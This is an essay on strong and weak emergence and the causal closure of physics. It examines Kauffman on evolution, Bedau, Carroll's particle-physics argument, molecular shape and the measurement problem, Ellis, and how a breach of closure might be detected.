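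This is a good reason for biologists to study organisms and populations, but it does not show that the physical description leaves anything undetermined. Longo and colleagues also say that phase spaces are not "already there" in nature, and that physicists invent them to make phenomena intelligible. If so, a change in the phase space of evolution may only be a change in the description biologists need, and not in the laws of physics. They could reply that the physicist's phase space is also an invention and deserves no special authority. That reply would weaken both the reductionist's claim that physical laws determine everything and, equally, the claim that life is not bound by those laws.

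Quantum chance is a separate reason to doubt that laws entail evolution. A mutation can begin when protons shift within a base pair, and ordinary chemistry can amplify the change until it affects the whole organism. On most interpretations of quantum mechanics, no law determines the outcome of a single such event. The state of the early Earth may therefore not have guaranteed that swim bladders would evolve.

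Kauffman acknowledges that quantum mechanics still entails the possible outcomes and determines how their probabilities change. A reductionist who says only that physics determines the probabilities can accept all this. Longo and colleagues object that there are no such probabilities, because a probability requires a known range of outcomes, such as the six faces of a die. Nobody can assign probabilities to functions that nobody has thought of, but physicists can assign them to physical outcomes without knowing what those outcomes will be useful for.

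### Where do explanations end?

Kauffman often presents his argument as an answer to the physicist Steven Weinberg. In *Beyond Reductionism* (Kauffman, 2007), he quotes Weinberg's remark that the "explanatory arrows always point downward", from societies to people, organs, cells, chemistry and finally physics. Elsewhere, he takes Weinberg to mean that the fundamental laws entail everything that happens. *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* therefore concludes that no "final theory" is possible for a universe that contains even one evolving biosphere.

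But Weinberg's remark is about where a series of "why" questions ends. Someone who asks why swim bladders float, then why gases are lighter than water, and keeps asking why will eventually reach the laws of physics, even if no one could have predicted swim bladders. In his 1995 essay *Reductionism Redux*, Weinberg explicitly made an exception for initial conditions and historical accidents, so an unforeseeable organ is not a counterexample to his view.

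Kauffman's better argument against Weinberg concerns natural selection itself. Selection could operate on organisms with a different chemistry, or perhaps in a universe with slightly different physical constants. A physicist might deduce that certain molecules reproduce and vary, but the physics of that one case would not yield the general principle. Kauffman concludes that selection is a new law and that here the explanatory arrows point upward.

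This is multiple realizability again, and it gives biologists a good reason to keep the general principle. But Kauffman also says that evolution by natural selection *follows* once there is reproduction with heritable variation. If we add the condition that some variants reproduce more than others, his claim is close to a mathematical truth. Like arithmetic, it applies to many kinds of things without influencing them.

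In a response to Kauffman on Science 2.0, the biologist and philosopher Massimo Pigliucci separates two kinds of reductionism. Material reductionism is the view that everything consists of the same basic stuff, and he thinks it would be silly for anyone but a dualist to deny it. Process reductionism is the stronger view that causation always originates at the bottom level. Pigliucci doubts this because the collapse of the American housing market is easier to understand by studying people and institutions than by studying quarks.

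Pigliucci also asks whether the emergence Kauffman describes is epistemological or ontological. An engineer designing a bridge does not calculate what its particles will do. If emergence is epistemological, this is only because the calculation would take too long. If it is ontological, even unlimited computing power would not help, because new causes appear at higher levels. Kauffman believes in ontological emergence and gives the origins of life, agency and consciousness as examples. Pigliucci thinks these are poor examples because scientists understand them so little. He prefers water, whose properties differ from those of separate hydrogen and oxygen atoms.

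Our inability to list functions looks more like a limit on knowledge than a limit on what laws determine. In Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman says he has been "hamstrung" because he cannot see how to know the variables in advance, and he wonders how anyone could begin a theory of the biosphere's future. This is a real difficulty for a theorist. But in step 5 of his argument, he concludes that no law determines what nobody can write down, and he does not supply the further reason this conclusion needs.

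### Bedau's weak emergence

In his 1997 article *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau offers another way to understand the same facts. He defines weak emergence more narrowly than most philosophers do, requiring more than compatibility with causal closure. Under his definition, a large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

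In the Game of Life, which Rosas and colleagues used in their test, a single rule determines everything that follows from a starting pattern, but you have to run the game to find out what will happen. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are, and every other cell is off at the next step. One starting pattern, the R-pentomino, has only five cells. It grows, breaks apart and sends out small moving patterns, and it settles down only after 1,103 steps, with 116 cells on.

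On an unlimited grid, no general method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, so no program can list all and only the patterns that survive forever. Yet those patterns form a well-defined set, and a simple rule entails every step of their history. This is a counterexample to the idea that neither set theory nor laws can apply to possibilities that nobody can list.

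People have also built working computers out of patterns in the Game of Life, though nobody needed to know about such uses to state the rule or run it. On Bedau's reading, swim bladders are similar. Physics determines how the particles move, or the odds of their moving one way or another, but there may be no quicker way to learn what evolves than to follow the whole process. Chance mutations fit this account because Bedau counts each chance event as an external condition fed into the simulation.

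Nobody has simulated a fish from its particles, let alone the evolution of fish, so the comparison does not prove that Bedau's reading is correct. But we should expect unforeseeable functions on both his view and Kauffman's, so the existence of such functions is not evidence for the stronger kind of emergence.

### Agency and real possibilities

Kauffman also argues for emergence from agency, the capacity to act on one's own behalf. In a 2006 paper that Van der Merwe quotes, Kauffman and the philosopher Philip Clayton propose five conditions that they think are together enough for agency in its simplest form:

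- The system reproduces by catalysing its own formation.
- It carries out cycles of work.
- It has a boundary that marks it off as an individual.
- It does work that builds constraints, which in turn channel further work.
- It has evolved to choose and act in response to such things as food and poison.

Van der Merwe objects that the last condition is circular. Choice and action already involve purpose, so they cannot help explain how purposeful things arise from things without purposes. Kauffman and Clayton reply that a bacterium "chooses" only in a minimal sense, but Van der Merwe thinks that even a minimal choice involves purpose.

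The objection is fair, though Kauffman can avoid it. In a paper circulated at the Seven Pines Symposium, he and his colleagues describe a cell with a receptor for "yuck", their word for a harmful substance. When yuck binds to the receptor, it sets off a chain of signals that moves the cell away. If this is all that "choice" means, the definition is not circular. But a chemist could then explain the choice in terms of molecules, and agency would give Kauffman no argument against reductionism.

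Van der Merwe also objects to Kauffman's account of possibilities. Kauffman and the philosopher Arran Gare argue that possibilities are real, partly because scientists have to assume that their experiments could have turned out differently. On this view, a swim bladder existed as a possibility once there were lungfish, before any fish had one. Van der Merwe replies that Kauffman never explains what determines which possibilities exist. Kauffman cannot appeal to the "fourth law" he has proposed for biospheres, because he thinks that law emerges along with life.

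Kauffman could drop this part of his theory without losing much biology. A biologist who says that swim bladders became possible once fish had lungs may mean only that a few small changes could now turn a lung into a swim bladder. Reductionists have no reason to deny this, because it describes how existing bodies can vary under existing laws.

### Does selection act from whole to part?

In the paper that Van der Merwe quotes, Kauffman and Clayton argue that extinction involves downward causation. The sole survivor of a species dies "as a whole organism", they write, yet its death changes which molecules the biosphere contains. The last known thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, died in a zoo in Hobart in 1936, and no thylacine has since made the proteins peculiar to its species. The death's effect on molecules came afterwards, when the body decayed and no thylacines remained to make new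 proteins. Kim does not object to an organism affecting what exists later, and Craver and Bechtel could describe the death itself as the animal's parts failing to keep one another working.

Kauffman and Roli argue that "selection is downward causation" because it acts on whole organisms and thereby alters their parts. But as with Campbell's termites, the fish that floated well affected which molecules later fish contained, not the molecules in their own bodies. Longo and colleagues add an example within a single lifetime, in which chemical tags on DNA change how active a gene is. Enzymes attach those tags, so one part of a cell is acting on another.

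Whether a law entails the course of evolution is a separate question from whether wholes act on their parts. On most interpretations of quantum mechanics, no law determines when a radium atom will decay, but this does not suggest that the atom as a whole acts on its nucleus. Conversely, Broad thought that emergent wholes had special powers and followed strict laws. So even if Kauffman is right that no law entails the course of evolution, that does not show that wholes act on their parts.

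To show that, he would need evidence that molecules inside an organism behave differently from what physics predicts, given everything around them. In 2007 he wrote that emergence does not violate any laws of physics. According to Van der Merwe, he has since argued that quantum possibilities appear and disappear instantaneously, and that this violates causal closure. That argument depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics, and the unpredictability of swim bladders does not support it.

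## Is the physical world causally closed?

Physicalists of both kinds expect that the molecules in an organism always behave as physics predicts, while strong emergentists expect that some of them do not. In *Molecular Models and the Question of Physicalism*, Hendry (1999) complains that physicalists present closure as an empirical claim but rarely give detailed empirical arguments for it. The philosopher David Papineau and the physicist Sean Carroll give two of the fullest such arguments.

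### Conservation laws and physiology

In *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001), Papineau argues that closure became the usual view only in the twentieth century, and that evidence explains the change. Descartes thought that nature preserves the total of size times speed, whatever the direction of motion. A mind could therefore steer particles in the brain without breaking any law. Leibniz objected that nature also preserves momentum, which has a direction, so steering would break a law. Newton's mechanics again allowed non-physical causes, because it set no limit on the number of kinds of force. A physiologist could add a vital force to gravity and magnetism without contradicting Newton.

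The conservation of energy, which physicists accepted in the middle of the nineteenth century, ruled out only some special forces. Suppose that a force acts only on particles in a living brain. The total energy of those particles is then:

E = T + V + W

Suppose a system of particles has total energy E = T + V + W, where T is their kinetic energy, V is the potential energy due to known forces, and W is the potential energy due to an additional, special force. If W depends only on where the particles are, E stays constant even though the special force changes how they move, just as a pendulum keeps its total energy while gravity speeds it up and slows it down. Conservation of energy therefore rules out a mind that adds energy from nowhere, but not a special force of this kind.

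Papineau thinks that physiology settled the matter. In the 1890s, Max Rubner kept a dog in a chamber that measured heat, and found that the dog's heat output matched the energy from its food to within about 1 per cent. This is good evidence against a large unknown source of energy, but the experiment could have missed a small one. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, so an error of 1 per cent is 1 joule per second. Opening an ion channel takes roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so 1 joule could open about a hundred million channels per second for every neuron in the brain.

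Later experiments studied processes within cells. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the currents across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre and used them to calculate how fast an impulse should travel. Their result was 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured speed of 21.2. The impulse did not seem to need a vital force. But they took several numbers in their equations from measurements of the fibre, not from particle physics, and they had removed the fibre from the squid.

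McLaughlin's remark that there is no evidence for emergent powers has to be read with these limits in mind. He did not rule out such powers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the basic equations of physics take forces or energies as inputs, and an emergent one could be entered like any other. McLaughlin argued that if emergent powers existed, scientists should by now have seen signs of an unknown interaction in complex systems, as they once did with the weak nuclear force.

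### The argument from particle physics

Carroll starts from particles instead of living things. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), he argues roughly as follows:

1. To affect a brain, an unknown force would have to act on the electrons, protons and neutrons in it.
2. In quantum field theory, forces come with particles, and any particle that acts on ordinary matter can also appear when pieces of ordinary matter collide.
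3. Experimenters have produced collisions with trillions of times the energy of a chemical reaction. They have also searched for faint long-range forces between ordinary objects.
4. So any force they have missed is too weak, or has too short a range, to make a difference to a neuron.

This argument is strong against an unknown force that acts everywhere but weaker against one that appears only in brains, because the experiments involve a few particles at a time or lumps of inert matter. To extend the results to brains, Carroll relies on locality, the principle that what happens at a point depends only on the fields at and very near that point. If locality holds, an electron in a neuron behaves as it would in a rock with the same fields around it. Locality has passed every test so far, but a strong emergentist denies that it holds in brains.

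The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues more generally that physicists confirm their fundamental laws in small, carefully shielded systems, which gives them little reason to think the laws govern everything else. MRI scanners provide a partial answer. They rely on hydrogen nuclei in a magnetic field responding to radio waves at about 42.6 megahertz per tesla. Nuclei in the brain of someone who is awake and thinking respond at almost exactly the frequency physicists measure in a flask of water. This is a direct test inside an organised whole, but only of one property of one kind of particle.

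Unusual organisation need not involve unusual forces. Bishop's *The Physics of Emergence* quotes Erwin Schrödinger, who expected living matter to work in ways that the "ordinary laws of physics" do not cover. He attributed this to how organisms are built and denied that a "new force" directs their atoms.

### Powers that depend on organisation

Strong emergentists think that the universe could contain basic powers that no experiment on simple systems would reveal. Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong worked out a version of this view in 2005, in which particles have some dispositions that are active almost all the time, such as those that go with mass and charge. Particles may also have dispositions that only a certain kind of organisation triggers. When enough particles form a working brain, they act together to cause a new property of the whole, perhaps the feeling of thirst, and that property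 then helps to cause what happens next in the brain.

The cause comes before the effect at each stage, so the account avoids the circularity Kim found in same-moment causation. It also implies that someone who had watched every particle in the universe until just before the first brain formed would have had no evidence that a new basic power was about to appear. Critics find it arbitrary that the power should appear only at that point. O'Connor replies that it is reasonable to expect that nature forms a single causal system, but not that it works the same way everywhere. Electromagnetism was also once an addition to physics, and physicists accepted it because of the evidence.

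Carl Gillett holds that a whole can have a property that its parts fully realize, and that this property can give the parts powers they would lack if only the laws that govern simpler groups of parts applied. An ion in a neuron, for example, might respond to a voltage differently from an ion in salt water because of the neuron it belongs to. Gillett calls this relation "non-productive", meaning that the whole does not push its parts or pass energy to them. The relation resembles the constraints and formal causes that some biologists favour, but Mossio and colleagues think that the ordinary laws cover the parts of an organism in their actual arrangement. Gillett's view denies this, so on his view closure fails.

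Gillett's evidence is that several scientists who study complex systems take this possibility seriously. He does not claim that anyone has shown it to happen. His evidence is a reason to look for such powers, but not yet to believe in them.

### Did the parts have the powers all along?

O'Connor himself raised what philosophers now call the collapse objection. If neurons produce a new power whenever they form a brain, then each neuron was always disposed to help produce it in those conditions. The supposedly new power then seems to belong to the neurons, and a full list of their powers would have included it from the start. Kim's causal inheritance principle has a similar result, because it gives a higher-level property only the powers of the lower-level property that realizes it.

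One reply is that a disposition to produce a power is different from the power itself. An acorn is disposed to become a tree that can hold up a tree house, but the acorn can't hold one up. Wilson suggests another reply, which is to count a power as emergent relative to a list of basic interactions. If the list contains gravity, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces, a power that none of them can account for is emergent, no matter what has it.

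O'Connor and Wong add an argument from chance, using an imaginary but coherent case. Suppose that a certain arrangement of neurons only sometimes produces a lasting emergent state, and that the neurons are in the same physical condition either way. An hour later, the neurons behave differently depending on whether the state arose. An emergentist can explain this by the state, which has been present ever since. Someone who accepts only the powers of neurons would have to say that an event an hour ago affects the neurons now, with nothing in between to carry the influence.

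Shoemaker accepts that emergent powers collapse into powers of the particles, but he still defends emergence. He distinguishes powers that particles show in any surroundings from "micro-latent" powers, which they show only in certain arrangements. His version shows that the collapse objection does little to undermine emergence.

If an ion in a brain moved differently from what the known laws predict, physicists would be equally surprised whether or not the power behind the movement was the ion's own. Collapse changes what the power belongs to, but it doesn't change the prediction.

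### Does physics leave out the shape of molecules?

The best scientific candidate for strong emergence is the shape of molecules, which are much simpler than brains. It is Robin Hendry's main example in *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry*, where he argues that chemistry may well contain strongly emergent properties that involve downward causation. Hendry disagrees with Paul Dirac, who wrote in 1929 that physicists knew the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" and that only the difficulty of solving the equations held them back.

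The full quantum description of an isolated molecule starts from its Hamiltonian:

H = Tₙ + Tₑ + Vₙₙ + Vₑₑ + Vₙₑ

The first two terms are the kinetic energies of the nuclei and the electrons. The other three are the electrical energies of the interactions between nuclei, between electrons, and between nuclei and electrons. H does not specify which atom is bonded to which. Ethanol and methoxymethane are isomers, molecules with the same atoms bonded differently. Both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, so they have the same H. Yet at room temperature ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is a liquid and methoxymethane is a gas.

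H is also the same in every direction in space, and its stationary states, which do not change with time, share this symmetry. Hydrogen chloride is an acid because its charge is lopsided, with the chlorine end negative, but this asymmetry averages to zero in any stationary state of H. Hendry concludes that the asymmetry is "not conferred by the molecule's physical basis".

In practice, chemists get shapes by a method that Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer introduced in 1927:

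1. Treat the nuclei, which are thousands of times heavier than electrons, as fixed in some arrangement.
2. Calculate the lowest energy the electrons can have around them.
3. Repeat this for other arrangements.
4. Look for arrangements where any small change would raise the energy. These are the stable shapes.

Hendry objects that the method assumes the structure it is supposed to explain. Lombardi, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?*, add that a nucleus with an exact position and no motion conflicts with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and that chemists choose the starting arrangements from experience. The point about experience is weaker, because a chemist with unlimited computing power could try every arrangement and would find both ethanol and methoxymethane. But the step of fixing the nuclei would still not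 come from the full equation.

For small molecules, researchers can now do without the Born-Oppenheimer approximation. *Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Molecular Structure Theory* (2018) describes calculations that treat electrons and nuclei together, in which the three nuclei of H₂D⁺ (two protons and a deuteron) mostly form a triangle. McKenzie reports that Lang and colleagues found the triangular shape of D₃⁺ in the same way, and takes this to show that quantum theory can predict structure in practice. *Permutation invariant multi-scale full quantum neural network wavefunction* (2026) obtains molecular geometry from a neural network's approximation of the full wavefunction.

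These results also explain why the zero for hydrogen chloride is less damaging than it looks. A molecule that is equally likely to point in any direction is not lopsided on average, even if its chlorine end is always the negative one. The distance between the nuclei and the way the electrons gather around the chlorine can both be part of a symmetrical state. Isomers and mirror-image molecules are harder cases, and Lang and colleagues themselves call mirror-image molecules an open problem.

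### Mirror images and the measurement problem

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Call the two states L and R. Since H does not distinguish left from right, its lowest-energy state is an equal combination of both:

|+⟩ = (|L⟩ + |R⟩)/√2

The next state up, |−⟩, has a minus sign in place of the plus. When chemists measure a molecule's handedness, they always find L or R, never the combined state |+⟩.

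Part of the answer, which Friedrich Hund gave in 1927, is that a molecule that starts out left-handed can stay that way for a very long time. If ΔE is the difference in energy between |+⟩ and |−⟩, the chance of finding it right-handed after a time t is:

P(R) = sin²(ΔE·t/2ħ)

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The ammonia molecule is a pyramid that can turn inside out. Its ΔE corresponds to a frequency of about 24 gigahertz, so it flips in about 20 trillionths of a second. For a sugar molecule, ΔE is so small that no one would ever see it flip. The equation explains why handedness lasts, but not how a molecule came to have one handedness rather than the other.

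Franklin and Seifert, in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, argue that this gap has nothing special to do with molecules. They use Tim Maudlin's statement of the measurement problem, which consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

- The wavefunction describes a system completely.
- The wavefunction always changes according to a linear equation, such as Schrödinger's.
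- Measurements have single, definite outcomes.

If the equation is linear, a combination of L and R leads to a combination of "the instrument shows L" and "the instrument shows R", never to just one of them. The same happens when a physicist measures a single electron's spin. Each main proposal for solving the problem gives up one claim. De Broglie and Bohm's theory adds exact particle positions to the wavefunction, collapse theories change the equation, and Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory holds that every outcome occurs. Franklin and Seifert argue that each proposal also deals with the puzzles about structure, though in some of them an isolated molecule has no definite shape.

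This seriously weakens the case for strong emergence. If the mismatch between the equation and the observed result shows new powers, they have appeared in a lone electron, which is not an organised whole.

Lombardi and colleagues reply that choosing one outcome is not enough. They say a symmetrical state must contain every possible isomer with equal probability, whereas laboratories find only a few. The claim about equal probability is true of mirror images but does not seem to be true of isomers in general. Rotating or reflecting an ethanol molecule, or swapping its identical nuclei, never produces methoxymethane, so symmetry does not require the two to be equally likely. Ethanol also has noticeably less energy than methoxymethane.

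H is also only part of a physical description, which must include the quantum state as well. A bottle of ethanol and a bottle of methoxymethane are in different quantum states because people made them differently. Seifert (2020), in *The strong emergence of molecular structure*, explains why emergentists should care. If two isomers had the same physical basis, structure would not supervene on the physical, and Hendry's own view requires that it does.

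Other objections are harder to dismiss. Some chemists and philosophers think that a molecule's surroundings break the symmetry, but Hendry points out that the surroundings are also molecules, and the equation for the whole system is just as symmetrical. *Relational quantum mechanics, causal composition, and molecular structure* (2024) argues that choosing an interpretation of quantum mechanics is not enough without a detailed account of how interactions shape molecules. Even *Is Chemistry Really Founded in Quantum Mechanics?* (2020), which emphasises the problem of isomers, accepts that the information about them must be in the Hamiltonian "somehow". Nobody has derived the structure of a large molecule from the full equation alone, but this gap in what chemists can explain would become evidence against closure only if a calculation gave the wrong answer.

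### Consciousness

Many strong emergentists consider the mind a better candidate for strong emergence than any molecule. They argue that the way red looks does not seem to consist of anything neurons do, that one subject experiences sight and sound together though they depend on separate parts of the brain, and that people seem to choose freely. Physicalists answer that such impressions can mislead. For example, the unity of consciousness seems to weaken in patients after surgeons separate their brain hemispheres.

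These arguments are based on how experience seems, and none includes evidence of a neuron behaving unexpectedly. Someone who finds them convincing can either predict that some neuron departs from the known laws or accept, with the epiphenomenalists, that feelings have no effects. Another possible exception to closure comes from the measurement problem in quantum mechanics. The physicist Eugene Wigner suggested in the 1960s that a conscious observer makes a measurement have a single outcome. This would break closure every time someone looked at an instrument, but few physicists now accept the idea.

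### Ellis's closure of all levels

In *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, George Ellis (2020) argues, against physicalists, that only all the levels together, from particles up to societies, are causally closed. When governments restricted travel during the coronavirus pandemic, thousands of aircraft stayed on the ground, and so did the billions of particles in them. Ellis argues that no account of particle physics alone would include the reason.

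Ellis's more technical argument concerns crystals. The laws for electrons and nuclei are the same at every point in space, while a crystal has atoms at some points and gaps at others. He concludes that nobody could derive the crystal from those laws, even in principle, and that a description of its electrons must include the crystal.

Symmetrical laws often have unsymmetrical solutions. Gravity acts the same way in every direction, yet the Earth orbits the Sun in one plane. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi 2025) gives the example of a fridge magnet, which loses its magnetism above about 450 °C. The same Hamiltonian, which favours no direction, describes the magnet above and below that temperature, but below it the magnet is magnetised in one direction. The new laws that describe its behaviour are "fully compatible" with the underlying ones. Bishop notes that Philip Anderson, the physicist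 who made broken symmetry central to discussions of emergence, also accepted that everything obeys the fundamental laws. He denied only that anyone could reconstruct the world from them.

The reply about the pandemic is the same as for computers, since a complete physical description includes the brains of ministers and the ink on their orders. In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020), Ellis considers this reply from a critic he calls Carlo. Ellis accepts that one can then trace what happens at any chosen physical level, but insists that causation is equally real at the other levels. He therefore no longer disputes closure as physicalists define it. He uses "closure" to mean something closer to the closure of constraints, and a non-reductive physicalist can share his claim that higher levels are real causes.

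Ellis also argues that quantum uncertainty undermines closure, since even perfect data would not determine a unique outcome. This argument, like Kauffman's appeal to chance mutations, counts against determinism but not closure.

### Are there causes in fundamental physics?

All of this assumes that physics contains causes. Bertrand Russell denied it in *On the Notion of Cause* (1913), long before Loewer doubted that production has a place there. Russell observed that astronomers can calculate how bodies move under gravity without calling anything a cause or an effect. Their equations also work in both directions in time. The present state of the solar system determines where the planets were last year as well as where they will be next year, but nobody thinks that the present causes the past.

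A century later, Cronin and Walker (2026), in *The Physics of Causation*, likewise write that current physics has no concept of cause. They want to add one, and to measure it by the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object, which they call its assembly index. Their example is taxol, a complex molecule that has essentially no chance of forming spontaneously, although a gram of yew bark contains about 10¹⁶ copies. They calculate the highest index an object could have and still turn up in detectable numbers without any selection:

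a = ⌊ln(N/M) / ln(1 + b)⌋ − 1

N is the number of objects in the sample, M is the number of copies an instrument needs to detect one kind of object, and b is the number of new possibilities that each step opens up. The brackets mean "round down". If N is 10²³, M is 10,000 and b is 9, the limit is 18 steps. If the theory is right, plentiful objects above the limit are signs of life. But each step in making taxol is a chemical reaction, so the theory redefines "cause" but gives no reason to think that physics is incomplete.

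Physicalists therefore have to say what a "physical cause" is. If it is whatever guarantees an effect by law, it must cover an enormous region. Influences can travel at up to the speed of light, so only the state of everything within 300,000 kilometres of a neuron would guarantee what it does one second from now. The firing pattern in the woman's brain falls far short of that. If a cause is instead whatever makes a difference to the effect, the firing pattern qualifies more easily, but her thirst may qualify too.

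The difficulty disappears if closure means only that the world's physical state and the laws fix what happens later, or the probability of it. Evidence from physiology and particle physics supports this version, which is enough to rule out strong emergence but too weak for Kim's argument. Kim has to identify one neural event as the cause that makes the thirst causally redundant.

### What would a breach look like?

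Ion channels would be a good place to look for a departure from the known physical laws. Physiologists can remove a small patch of membrane from a neuron and measure how often a channel in it opens at a given voltage. Suppose the same kind of channel opened more often in the brain of someone who was thirsty, even with the same voltage, temperature and chemistry around it. If the difference came and went with the thirst, and no ordinary physical influence could explain it, that would be evidence against causal closure.

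If physicists discovered a new influence, they might add a term to their equations and call the influence physical, as they more or less did with the weak nuclear force. But if anything they discover counts as physical, closure is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. To keep closure testable, one has to specify the physical laws in advance, as those that physicists have established for matter outside organisms.

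An emergent power could also act by shifting probabilities, which would be much harder to detect. If the known laws gave some event in a synapse a 50 per cent chance and thirst raised it to 50.1 per cent, an experimenter would need about six million trials to be confident of the difference. Over that many trials, small changes in temperature or chemistry could easily produce a shift of the same size. The failure to find emergent powers so far is therefore much stronger evidence against large departures from physics than against small ones.
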